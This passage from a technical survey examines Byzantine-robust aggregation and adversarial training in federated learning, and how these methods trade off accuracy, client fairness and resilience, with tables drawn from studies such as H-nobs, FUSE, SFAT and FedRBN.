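Norm filters have one advantage when clients' data differ, which is that their error has a limit even if honest updates don't cluster together. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *H-nobs*, therefore combined a norm filter with q-FFL's loss-based weights. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is Byzantine and the server drops a share $\beta \ge \alpha$ of the updates, the result $G$ satisfies

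$$\|G - \nabla H\| \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha}{1-\beta}\,\|\nabla H\| + \max_{i \text{ honest}} \|g_i - \nabla H\|,$$

where $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient and $\nabla H$ is the average that the server would get if everyone were honest. The last term is the distance of the most unusual honest client from that average, so the guarantee weakens as clients become more different.

The paper's example shows how bad the allowed error can be. Three clients have gradients of 4, 5 and 6, but the second is malicious and sends −5.98 instead of 5. The filter drops the gradient with the largest magnitude, which is the honest 6. The average of the other two is −0.99, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

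Fairness weighting makes a filter that rejects unusually long updates more likely to reject honest clients. The q-FFL method multiplies each update by the client's loss to the power $q$. If two clients have equally long updates but losses of 0.5 and 2, the second client's weighted update is four times as long as the first's at $q = 1$ and 16 times as long at $q = 2$. The filter then rejects the client that q-FFL was supposed to help. If clients send only the weighted update, the server can't tell whether a high loss or an attack made it long.

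Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on a spam dataset with 20 clients and no attackers. Eight clients held only spam and 12 held only legitimate messages. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the variance in accuracy across clients. Lower variance means greater fairness between clients.

| Strength of fairness weighting | No filter | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
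| $q = 0$ | 92.5%, 480 | 92.7%, 389 | 92.5%, 396 | 92.2%, 392 |
| $q = 1$ | 91.3%, 269 | 92.0%, 327 | 91.9%, 331 | 91.1%, 349 |
| $q = 2$ | 86.9%, 156 | 89.5%, 253 | 89.0%, 243 | 88.9%, 260 |

Raising $q$ from 0 to 1 cut the variance by 211 without a filter, but by only 65 when the filter dropped 20% of updates. Accuracy hardly changed at $q = 1$ and rose at $q = 2$, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed this. Without fairness weighting, the filter made the results more even, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to coincidence.

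The median and Krum did far worse on this dataset. At $q = 1$ with no attack, they reached 62% and 63% accuracy, about what a model would score by labeling every message legitimate. The norm filter's lowest accuracy under five attacks was 81.5%, compared with 71.1% for the trimmed mean. Variance rose under some attacks and fell under others, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the trade-off under attack.

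Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, drop the shortest updates as well as the longest, because an attacker can also send very short ones. On the spam data at $q = 1$, with random noise as the attack, their two-sided filter reached 92.0% accuracy with a variance of 116, compared with 89.1% and 350 for the one-sided filter. This comparison, which implies a large improvement in client fairness, is doubtful because the one-sided results for $q = 0$ and $q = 0.5$ are identical to those that Zhou and colleagues had published for a different division of the data, with no attack and no privacy noise. The two-sided filter still drops the longest updates, so it still conflicts with q-FFL. One possible reason for its lower variance is that the shortest updates tend to come from clients the model already serves well.

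### Checking what an update is made of

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, published in October 2026, look at the composition of an update as well as its size. The method assumes that clients differ only in their mix of classes, so that a cat looks the same at every client. An honest update is then a mixture of the updates that each class would produce on its own. The server can check this if it has some labelled data it trusts:

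1. For each class, the server computes the update that its own trusted examples would produce.
2. It finds the mixture of these class updates that comes closest to the client's update, without using a negative amount of any class.
3. It adds up the amounts in the mixture. If the total is more than 2.5 times the median client's total, the update counts as too large.
4. It measures how much of the update the mixture fails to explain. After rejecting updates that are too large, it spends its remaining rejections on those with the largest unexplained part.
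5. It combines the remaining updates, and uses the mixtures to estimate the clients' losses and keep the step from becoming too long.

Suppose three quarters of a client's examples are cats, one quarter are dogs, and its loss is 2. Without fairness weighting, the cat and dog amounts would be 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. With $q = 1$ they are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, but the proportions stay the same. If an attacker reversed this update, fitting it would require negative amounts of both classes, which are not allowed. An earlier method, BOBA, also fits mixtures but requires the amounts to add up to 1, which they no longer do once clients scale their updates for fairness.

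Sun and colleagues checked which clients' updates each method rejected. In each round, ten honest clients and four malicious ones sent updates, and the researchers gave every method the number of malicious clients. They tested seven attacks on three image datasets and on AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories. In the table, "high-loss" means the 20% of honest updates with the highest losses, and "worst" means the attack under which a method rejected the most high-loss updates.

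| Dataset | Method | High-loss honest rejected | Same, worst attack | Malicious rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | H-nobs | 35.0% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
| | BOBA | 0.3% | 1.7% | 27.1% |
| | FUSE | 0.2% | 1.0% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | H-nobs | 35.7% | 91.7% | 61.1% |
| | BOBA | 5.6% | 21.7% | 36.8% |
| | FUSE | 1.7% | 5.7% | 96.1% |
| EMNIST | H-nobs | 24.0% | 70.2% | 66.1% |
| | BOBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
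| | FUSE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| AGNews | H-nobs | 22.2% | 80.0% | 68.6% |
| | BOBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.7% |
| | FUSE | 9.7% | 68.0% | 85.7% |

H-nobs always rejects four updates per round. On CIFAR-10 it caught about 2.5 of the four malicious ones, so it must have rejected roughly 1.5 of the ten honest ones, or 15%. High-loss clients had 35% of their updates rejected. On every dataset, H-nobs caught none of the malicious updates under at least one attack. In one attack that defeats it, malicious clients send the reverse of the average honest update. Averaging cancels out differences between clients, so this vector is fairly short and easily passes a length check. Under that attack, H-nobs ended at 12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

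FUSE was also more accurate under attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the seven attacks, FUSE reached 73.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 30 points above the next best method, FLTrust, which also uses trusted data. On the other three datasets, its lead was 4 to 17 points. Without an attack, it was 1 to 3 points less accurate than the best alternative on three of the four datasets.

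The failure on AGNews came from an attack called ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), which keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. In the audited rounds, FUSE caught none of these updates, so all four clients it rejected in each round were honest. High-loss clients were affected most. Accuracy was only 3.7 points lower than without an attack, so an operator would again have had little warning.

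The audit may also have been fairly easy for honest clients to pass, because their losses were close together. At one point in the CIFAR-10 training, a client at the 90th percentile had a loss only about 1.5 times that of a client at the 10th percentile. FUSE's size check starts rejecting updates at 2.5 times the median, and at $q = 2$ a loss of 1.6 times the typical value reaches that limit. A hospital whose patients have a disease that the model hasn't learned yet could easily exceed the limit.

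FUSE needs trusted examples of every class, and the main experiments used 20 per class. On MNIST, one per class worked nearly as well, with 90.3% accuracy under the worst attack compared with 92.4%. It is probably harder to find any examples at all of a rare class that only one client holds. The server also has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The check takes about 1.4 seconds per round, compared with 3 milliseconds for H-nobs.

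Attackers who know how FUSE works can get around it. Sun and colleagues lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6% with malicious updates that were plausible mixtures of classes. On the three image datasets, FUSE inspects only the model's final layer to save time. An attacker who sent an honest-looking final layer and reversed the rest made training collapse on all three.

### Guessing the number of attackers

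Most of these rules need an estimate of how many clients are malicious, and a cautious operator will tend to guess high. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of guessing high by setting FUSE to reject four updates per round when all ten clients were honest. Accuracy stayed about the same on MNIST, rose by 0.9 points on EMNIST and fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10. The clients with the highest losses kept only 53% to 79% of the influence that q-FFL gave them. On MNIST with one real attacker and a guess of four, they kept 69% to 75%.

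Sun and colleagues conclude that overestimating the number of attackers reduces fairness rather than accuracy. That is broadly right, apart from the drop on CIFAR-10, but it depends on measuring fairness by influence. On MNIST, when FUSE rejected four honest updates in every round, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients fell only from 89.3% to 89.2%. The rejections probably did little harm because other clients held similar data, but a client with rare data has no such substitute.

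Underestimating the number of attackers was worse for accuracy. With four attackers and only two updates rejected, accuracy under the worst attack on MNIST fell from 92.4% to 81.9%. The researchers also tried rejecting only updates with unusually high scores instead of a fixed number. Without an attack, this rejected 3% to 6% of honest updates. But it caught only 71% to 79% of malicious ones, compared with 88% to 97% when a fixed number was rejected.

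Rance and Svoboda instead screened clients by outcome, rejecting any whose update made the model clearly less fair. On CIFAR-10, an attack meant to create unfairness widened the accuracy gap by only 0.3 points with this check, compared with 85 points without a defence. But in another small constructed example, the check rejected an honest client whose data made the model less fair at first but would have made it fairer later. Accuracy on that client's data fell from 100% to 75%.

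### Federations of four or six hospitals

Hospital federations often have fewer members than the aggregation rules assume. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (November 2026), Malkani tested eight of these rules on medical data divided by real hospital or region. The study comprised 54,214 training runs, in which every hospital and every valid pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker.

| Task | Members | Largest member's share of the data | Smallest member's share |
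|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | 40.9% | 6.2% |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | 28.6% | 4.6% |
| Skin lesions | 6 centres | 53.4% | 1.9% |

The study covers FedAvg, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and three other rules. Bulyan uses Krum to pick candidates and then takes their trimmed mean. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping starts from a reference point, limits how far each client's update can be from it, and averages the results.

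Malkani calls a rule valid if it has enough clients to work as intended. With $f$ attackers, Krum and Multi-Krum need at least $2f+3$ clients and Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$. For a single attacker, that means five clients for Krum and Multi-Krum, and seven for Bulyan.

| Rule | 4 members, 1 attacker | 6 members, 1 attacker | 6 members, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | valid | valid | valid |
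| Trimmed mean | same as median | valid | same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Bulyan | invalid | invalid | invalid |

With four hospitals and two attackers, no robust aggregation rule is valid. Bucketing doesn't help either, because four hospitals are too few to group and six would form only three groups.

Counting clients isn't enough if the server also weights them by size. A weighted median sorts the values and picks the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half. If one centre has 53.4% of the weight, the total always reaches half at that centre's value, so the weighted median copies its update. The weighted geometric median does nearly the same. Malkani calls this a data-share dictatorship. It occurs even when everyone is honest, and if the dominant centre attacks, a rule meant to resist attacks adopts the attack in full. Weighted centred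 clipping avoids this dictatorship in normal operation but also fails when the dominant centre attacks.

The study measured average performance and the worst-served member's performance, both without an attack. It used accuracy for the heart data and balanced accuracy, which counts every type of lesion equally, for the skin data.

| Rule | Weights | Heart: average, worst | Skin: average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
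| FedAvg | equal | 70.9%, 66.6% | 49.6%, 43.8% |
| FedAvg | by size | 74.3%, 63.0% | 54.8%, 48.8% |
| Median | equal | 72.8%, 69.8% | 44.3%, 37.1% |
| Median | by size | 73.8%, 58.8% | 48.9%, 33.5% |
| Centred clipping | equal | 73.4%, 70.7% | 49.4%, 43.5% |
| Centred clipping | by size | 74.7%, 61.6% | 54.6%, 48.8% |
| Krum | – | invalid | 23.2%, 17.7% |

On the heart data, the equally weighted median and centred clipping both improved the average and the worst hospital's result compared with equally weighted FedAvg, so robustness, accuracy and client fairness did not conflict in that comparison. On the skin data, the median lost five points on average and nearly seven at the worst centre, while centred clipping lost almost nothing. The size-weighted median let one client determine the result for the others, and one skin centre fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under size-weighted FedAvg.

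Robust rules can discount large members as well as small ones. With equal weights, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave less influence to members whose updates were far from the others. On the heart data, the outlying member was the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients. On the skin data, it was the largest centre, whose influence under the median fell to 48% of an equal share. The smallest skin centre gained influence, and its own accuracy rose from 76.6% under FedAvg to 91.3% under the geometric median. Krum shifted influence most on the cancer data, where it chose Canada, the smallest region, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would imply, and the model's score for ranking patients by survival fell from 82 to 69.

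### Damage from an attack or from missing data

When a large hospital attacks, the federation also loses its honest data. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating each run with the attacking hospital simply absent. The difference between the full honest federation and this run is the data loss, and the further drop under attack is the attack damage. These are the results in percentage points when Cleveland, the largest heart hospital, or the largest skin centre attacked:

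| Rule | Weights | Heart: data loss | Heart: attack damage | Skin: data loss | Skin: attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | equal | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| FedAvg | by size | −1.9 | −15.7 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median | equal | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median | by size | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping | equal | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Centred clipping | by size | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
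| Trimmed mean | by size | −20.6 | +6.0 | −12.1 | −3.0 |

With equal weights, the median and centred clipping blocked most of the attack, and most of the drop came from missing data. An operator who saw only the total drop might wrongly conclude that the defence had failed. The trimmed mean limited the damage even with size weights, because it removes extreme values by count and applies the weights only to the remaining values.

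Malkani describes the data loss as unavoidable, but the heart results suggest that much of it depends on the aggregation rule. Without Cleveland, FedAvg lost 8 points and the median lost 19. The median stopped the attack but still lost more in total than FedAvg (18.8 points against 15.4). Weighting the median by size reduced the total loss to 8.8 points. The paper recommends keeping size weights out of the robust step, which is clearly right for the skin data, where one centre holds more than half the records. No heart hospital holds that large a share, and there the advice would have reduced the attack damage but increased the total loss.

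Averages also hid a subtle attack on the heart data. Using the median as a defence made the worst-served honest hospital more vulnerable to a version of ALIE, which lowered that hospital's accuracy by 9.5 points under the median but barely changed it under equally weighted FedAvg.

Discounted hospitals usually still have good reason to take part. Staying out lowered accuracy on a hospital's own patients by up to 34 points on the heart data and up to 42 on the skin data. The exception was the skin federation under a dictatorship, where the five smaller centres lost less than one point by leaving because they were getting almost nothing from the other members.

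Malkani used simple models, and for the skin data trained only a final layer on top of a fixed image network. The cancer test data included only 32 deaths, so the cancer results for single regions are unreliable. The study also assumed that hospitals report their sizes truthfully. When weights depend on size, an attacker could claim enough records to become the dictator.

### Group fairness without an attacker

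Malkani compared hospitals, not groups of patients. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tested group fairness in decentralised learning, where clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of using a central server. It compared six robust methods with weighted averaging on three image datasets, using several attacks and patterns of connections between clients. All six reduced group fairness to varying degrees, even without an attack. The loss grew under subtle attacks such as ALIE.

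According to the study, the loss occurs because the methods treat statistical deviation as hostile and so penalise updates from minority clients. That fits the seven-client example, but the hospital results show that the unusual client may also be the largest one. Whether a robust rule harms a particular group depends on where the group's members are and how far their clients' updates lie from the rest. An operator can check this before any attack by training once with the defence on and once with it off, then comparing the results for each client and group.

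## Weighting clients for resilience to adversarial inputs and reliability under noise

Clients usually have to train on altered inputs to make the finished model resilient to adversarial ones. Screening out malicious clients does not do this. The server can influence the model's resilience by choosing which clients train on altered inputs and how much their updates count.

### Training on the worst small change

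In adversarial training, a client looks for the small change to each record that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. For a federation, the objective is

$$\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(f_w(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\bigr),$$

where $f_w$ is the model with parameters $w$, $\ell$ is the loss, $p_k$ is client $k$'s aggregation weight and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Clients approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Pejo used to measure resilience. Each attack takes several extra passes through the model, so this training requires roughly three to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

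Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered ("clean") inputs. Suppose that fur texture identifies an animal 95% of the time and body shape 85% of the time, but an attacker can make the texture indicate the wrong animal by changing a few pixels slightly. A model trained in the ordinary way would rely on texture and score 95% on clean images but 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained model would rely on shape and score 85% on both.

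A larger model can reduce this loss of accuracy. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a small and a large network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. The small network reached 66.6% accuracy on clean images and 54.3% under attack, while the large one reached 79.7% and 56.8%. However, phones often lack the memory to train the large network.

Most of these studies report accuracy under attack. Dividing it by clean accuracy gives approximately the resilience score.

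### Why differences between clients make it harder

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, measured the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES trains on clean images but adds a penalty for how much an attack changes the model's predictions. DBFAT is the method they propose.

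| Training | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8%, 1.1% | 61.1%, 2.7% |
| Standard adversarial | 58.8%, 26.1% | 15.3%, 13.0% |
| TRADES | 68.6%, 25.5% | 46.3%, 22.1% |
| DBFAT | 72.2%, 29.0% | 52.2%, 27.0% |

With non-IID clients, standard adversarial training has the highest resilience in the table, at 0.85, because the model is barely better than guessing among ten classes and so makes few correct predictions that an attack could change. This low accuracy may be specific to this set-up, since another table in the same paper gives 46.8% clean accuracy for what appears to be the same method on the same dataset.

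Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*. A client that holds mostly images of cats and dogs computes its attacks from a local model that leans towards those classes, so the altered images carry the same bias. The researchers found that the clients' models moved further from their average as the training attacks got stronger. Averaging models that are further apart gives a worse global model.

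### Slack federated adversarial training

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, SFAT, gives more weight to clients that cope well with attacks. Each client reports $L_k$, its average loss on its own adversarial examples. The server ranks the clients by $n_k L_k$ and multiplies the weights of the lowest-ranked ones by

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1,$$

before rescaling all the weights to add up to one. In several experiments, $\alpha$ was 1/11 and a fifth of the clients got the bonus. With five equal clients, the one with the lowest loss then has a weight of 0.23 and the others 0.19.

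These are the results for non-IID clients under FedAvg. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The last column is accuracy under AutoAttack divided by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard adversarial | 58.1% | 32.6% | 29.2% | 0.50 |
| | SFAT | 63.4% | 37.1% | 31.7% | 0.50 |
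| CIFAR-100 | standard adversarial | 34.6% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 0.35 |
| | SFAT | 35.7% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 0.35 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | standard adversarial | 91.5% | 69.0% | 66.6% | 0.73 |
| | SFAT | 91.3% | 72.0% | 68.9% | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-10, SFAT improved accuracy both on clean inputs and under AutoAttack, but the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack did not change. The gain under attack therefore came from higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy hardly changed and resilience rose slightly.

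SFAT weights clients in the opposite direction from q-FFL, which gives more weight to clients with high losses. Zhu and colleagues also tested the reverse of SFAT's rule, which they compare to agnostic federated learning, and it did worse than standard adversarial training. Weighting for resilience can therefore conflict with weighting for client fairness. The main results are averages, so it is unclear how much SFAT harms high-loss clients. The harm may be modest, because the extra weight is small and, in one experiment, the client that received it changed from round to round.

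The ranking is flawed when clients differ in size. A client with 100 records and a loss of 2 ranks below one with 600 records and a loss of 1, so the smaller client gets the bonus even though it copes worse with attacks. Clients also report their own losses, so a malicious one could claim a loss of zero. *Lorica* (2025) notes that most federated adversarial training methods assume honest clients.

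### Clients that cannot afford the training

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, let a few powerful clients do the adversarial training and pass the benefit on to the rest. Their method, FedRBN, uses batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal signals using their mean and variance. Attacked images produce different signals from clean ones, so a client that trains adversarially keeps two sets of these statistics. A client that can't afford the training has only the clean set, and the server estimates the missing one from the clients that have it:

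$$\hat\mu_k = \sum_{j \in S} a_{kj}\, \mu_j, \qquad a_{kj} = \frac{\exp(s_{kj}/0.01)}{\sum_{i \in S} \exp(s_{ki}/0.01)}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of clients that train adversarially, $\mu_j$ is client $j$'s mean for attacked images, and $s_{kj}$ is the similarity between the clean statistics of clients $k$ and $j$. The server estimates the variance in the same way. A difference of 0.02 in similarity changes the weight by a factor of about seven, so a client's estimates depend mainly on the clients most similar to it. The printed formula also divides by the number of clients in $S$, which would make the estimates too small if the weights already add up to one. The client then trains on its clean images with both sets of statistics, which takes about twice the computation of ordinary training but doesn't require generating attacked images.

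Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN with 50 clients on digits from five sources, and with 30 clients on DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and four other styles of image. In the baseline, clients keep their own statistics but don't share them. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | Clients that train adversarially | Baseline | FedRBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | all | 87.3%, 60.0% | 84.9%, 62.0% |
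| Digits | 20% | 86.4%, 41.2% | 87.3%, 55.8% |
| DomainNet | all | 60.2%, 35.2% | 61.6%, 35.7% |
| DomainNet | 20% | 63.2%, 20.3% | 62.5%, 28.1% |

FedRBN kept most of the resilience that full participation gave when only a fifth of the clients trained adversarially. The similarity weights contributed little, since equal weights gave 55.4% accuracy under attack on Digits and 27.5% on DomainNet, less than a percentage point below FedRBN. On DomainNet, sharing the statistics without the extra local training brought no benefit.

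FedRBN did much worse when Tang and colleagues tested it independently. In their federation, clients differed mainly in which classes they held, whereas Hong and colleagues had designed FedRBN for clients whose images look different. Tang and colleagues also simulated phones and other devices, most of which could not afford adversarial training on the whole model. They compared FedRBN with adversarial training by all clients and with FedProphet, their own method:

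| Method | CIFAR-10: clean, PGD | Caltech-256: clean, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All clients train the whole model adversarially | 79.7%, 56.8% | 46.6%, 19.8% |
| FedRBN | 84.8%, 42.9% | 78.4%, 3.1% |
| FedProphet | 77.8%, 59.2% | 45.0%, 19.7% |

An operator choosing by clean accuracy alone would have picked FedRBN on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. Under AutoAttack, FedRBN's accuracy fell to 39.8% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on Caltech-256.

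FedProphet gives every client some adversarial training that fits in its memory, so no client has to rely on others for its resilience. The server divides the network into modules, seven in the experiments, and the clients train them one after another, starting at the input. The smallest devices need about a fifth of the memory required to train the whole network. Clients with more memory and speed train several modules at once. For each module, the server averages the parameters from the clients that trained it, weighting each client by the size of its dataset.

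### Changing the local training instead

Other methods leave the client weights alone. DBFAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, reweights the records within each client. If an attack needs $d_i$ steps to change the prediction on record $i$, that record gets the weight

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j},$$

where the sum runs over the records in the current batch. Records that are easy to attack therefore count more. A second term in the loss penalises the local model for answering differently on an attacked image from the way the global model answers on the clean one.

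As printed, the formula barely distinguishes between records in a large batch. In a batch of four, records that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps get weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but in a batch of 32 with the same mix, the weights range only from 0.99 to 0.95. Yet removing the reweighting lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.2% to 48.4% and average accuracy under attack from 27.8% to 25.9%. The code may therefore scale the weights differently.

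*CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) corrects for clients that hold different classes. During training, each client adds the logarithm of its own class frequencies to the model's scores. At a client with 90% cats and 10% dogs, equal scores from the model then give a 90% chance of a cat, so the parameters don't have to encode how common cats are there. On a very unequal split of CIFAR-10 ($\alpha = 0.1$), CalFAT reached 64.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 47.0% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 31.1% under PGD, but only from 22.5% to 22.9% under AutoAttack. Because clean accuracy rose much more, resilience to AutoAttack fell from 0.48 to 0.35. CalFAT is still more accurate on both clean and attacked images, and many of its extra correct answers were presumably on difficult images that are easy to attack.

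*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) has each client learn a filter that suppresses the components of an image that attacks exploit, and train equally on clean and attacked images. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with the larger of two networks, clean accuracy rose from 74.5% under standard federated adversarial training to 77.5%, and accuracy under four attacks rose from 46–48% to 54–57%. With the smaller network, accuracy under attack rose by about five points, but clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The attackers computed their changes to the images from their own local models, without access to the victim's. Such attacks are weaker than those in the other studies, which had access to the model under test, so the figures are not comparable.

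*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) makes the clients' data more alike by giving each client part of a shared dataset with equal numbers of every class. This requires data that every client may see, which many hospitals and banks don't have.

### Wider gaps between classes

Adversarial training can help some classes much more than others. *GF-Score* (2026) cites work by Benz and colleagues in which accuracy under attack differed by more than 30 points between classes. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), Ma and colleagues found that training against larger input changes increased the inequality between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes a likely reason, which is that some classes resemble others. Cats look like dogs and deer, so a small change to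 an image of a cat can cause a model to misclassify it, while trucks resemble fewer other classes. Training that minimises the average loss may not correct this inequality, because the average does not measure differences between classes.

All of this evidence comes from centralised training. The closest federated results come from the two studies of non-IID clients. Chen and colleagues had each client train a copy of an already trained global model for one pass through its own data, then measured the local models' accuracy by class before averaging. Under the best competing method, some clients scored 0% on classes that were rare in their data, and CalFAT improved accuracy on most classes. Zhang and colleagues looked at one randomly chosen client and found lower accuracy on its rarer classes, with and without attacks. Neither result shows that adversarial training widened the gaps between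 classes in a global model. Testing that would require training the same federation with and without adversarial training and comparing accuracy on each class.

### Group fairness under attack

The evidence is more favourable for groups of people. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained centralised models on ADULT while limiting the demographic parity gap between men and women, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives balanced accuracy and the parity gap, first on clean and then on attacked records. EOD is women's true positive rate minus men's on clean records.

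| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | EOD | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | ordinary | 76.5%, 64.1% | .190, .239 | −.122 | .857 |
| | adversarial | 74.0%, 71.9% | .185, .192 | −.173 | .976 |
| | adversarial, parity limit | 69.1%, 67.3% | .091, .092 | +.030 | .981 |
| Small neural network | ordinary | 78.3%, 62.8% | .186, .242 | −.080 | .814 |
| | adversarial | 77.5%, 74.2% | .183, .189 | −.087 | .967 |
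| | adversarial, parity limit | 74.3%, 71.1% | .100, .096 | +.087 | .970 |

Adversarial training nearly stopped attacks from widening the parity gap, but left the original gap almost unchanged. The parity limit then halved the gap without reducing resilience, but accuracy fell by three to five points.

The limit also reversed the EOD. With the neural network, creditable high earners who were women were less likely to be recognised than men before the limit, and more likely after it. The gap was .087 both times, so a report that gave only absolute values would show no change. The standard deviations were about .05, so the exact sizes are uncertain. It is an open question whether the same pattern holds in a federation, where clients may start with different gaps.

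### Noisy inputs and wrong labels

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee reliability under random noise. Adversarially trained image models usually learn to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, while the noise Pejo used had a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25/255. Random noise is much less harmful than an attack of the same size, so the training may still help, but an operator has to measure reliability separately.

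Clients with poor data could affect reliability in opposite ways. A hospital with an old scanner may train on grainy images with correct diagnoses, while another trains on sharp images with wrong diagnoses. Suppose two measurements both separate sick from healthy patients perfectly, but the first differs by 2 units between the groups and the second by only 0.1. On clean data, a model that uses only the second measurement looks as good as one that uses the first. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would change about 31% of its answers and almost none of the other model's. Training on noisy inputs with correct labels penalises the fragile model, whereas training on randomly wrong labels favours neither model.

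Both hospitals would probably have a high loss, so rules that treat loss as a sign of quality can't distinguish them. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) includes a typical rule of this kind:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\exp(h_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j/T)}, \qquad h_k = \frac{1}{L_k + \epsilon}.$$

Here $L_k$ is the client's training loss, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $T$ is 0.5. For three clients with losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The method also sets a minimum weight of 0.05 so that every client keeps some influence. FedLW, which *FedSCAM* (2026) describes, likewise uses training loss to give noisy clients less weight.

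If the third client has wrong labels, reducing its weight should help. If it has grainy images, the rule removes much of the training data from which the model could learn to tolerate grain. The global model might then score better on clean test images and worse at the hospital with the old scanner. This is a prediction from how the rules work, and it may not hold if the noise is so strong that the model can't learn anything from the images.

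*FedPCA* (2025) tries to protect clients with rare data when other clients have wrong labels. *FedTilt* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to some training records and treats them as outliers that the model should resist rather than learn to handle. *FedDAG* (2026) gives clients images with different kinds of corruption and tests the models on clients left out of training, but it compares algorithms, not federations with and without the corrupted data. In *DART* (2025), clients train on clean data and the server makes the model tolerate common corruptions, so the method doesn't rely on noisy clients or add computation on weak devices.

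It is unclear whether anyone has directly tested if clients with noisy inputs make a global model more reliable. A simple experiment would be to train the same federation three times, once with the noisy client at its normal weight, once with its weight reduced, and once with clean versions of its records. The comparison should use models of similar accuracy and test them on the noisy client's kind of noise and on a kind that no client had.

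## Choosing a compromise and checking it

When no model is best on every quality, someone has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. The main methods for deciding this differ in their assumptions and in who sets the numbers.

| Way of deciding | Assumption | Who sets what |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | a gain on one quality can make up for a loss on another | the operator sets the rate of exchange |
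| Minimum levels | some levels are not negotiable | a regulator or the members set the levels, and the operator maximises the rest |
| Search for Pareto-optimal models | the operator can afford to train many candidates | someone picks from the list afterwards |
| Separate models | each client has enough data and may use its own model | each client sets its own balance |

### Weights and minimum levels

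In the earlier example with clients A, B and C, only two groups are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other group does better on one quality without doing worse on the other. All three clients together reach an accuracy of 0.80 and a fairness of 0.87, while B and C alone reach 0.66 and 0.95. Every other group is worse on both qualities than one of these two. For example, A and B reach 0.78 and 0.82, both lower than the values for all three clients.

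Leaving out A lowers accuracy by 0.14 and raises fairness by 0.08, so a weighted sum picks B and C only if fairness counts more than 1.75 times as much as accuracy (0.14/0.08). For a lender, that means 14 more wrong decisions per 100 applicants in return for narrowing the gap in approval rates by eight percentage points. People may find this trade-off easier to debate than abstract weights. The weights also have to be set again whenever a measure changes. For example, a stronger test attack lowers the resilience scores and changes the differences between models.

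Ranking clients by a weighted score can lead to a different selection than comparing groups of clients. With equal weights, A has the lowest combined Shapley value of the three, so a server that kept the top two clients would drop it. Yet the full group's average score is 0.835, compared with 0.805 for B and C together.

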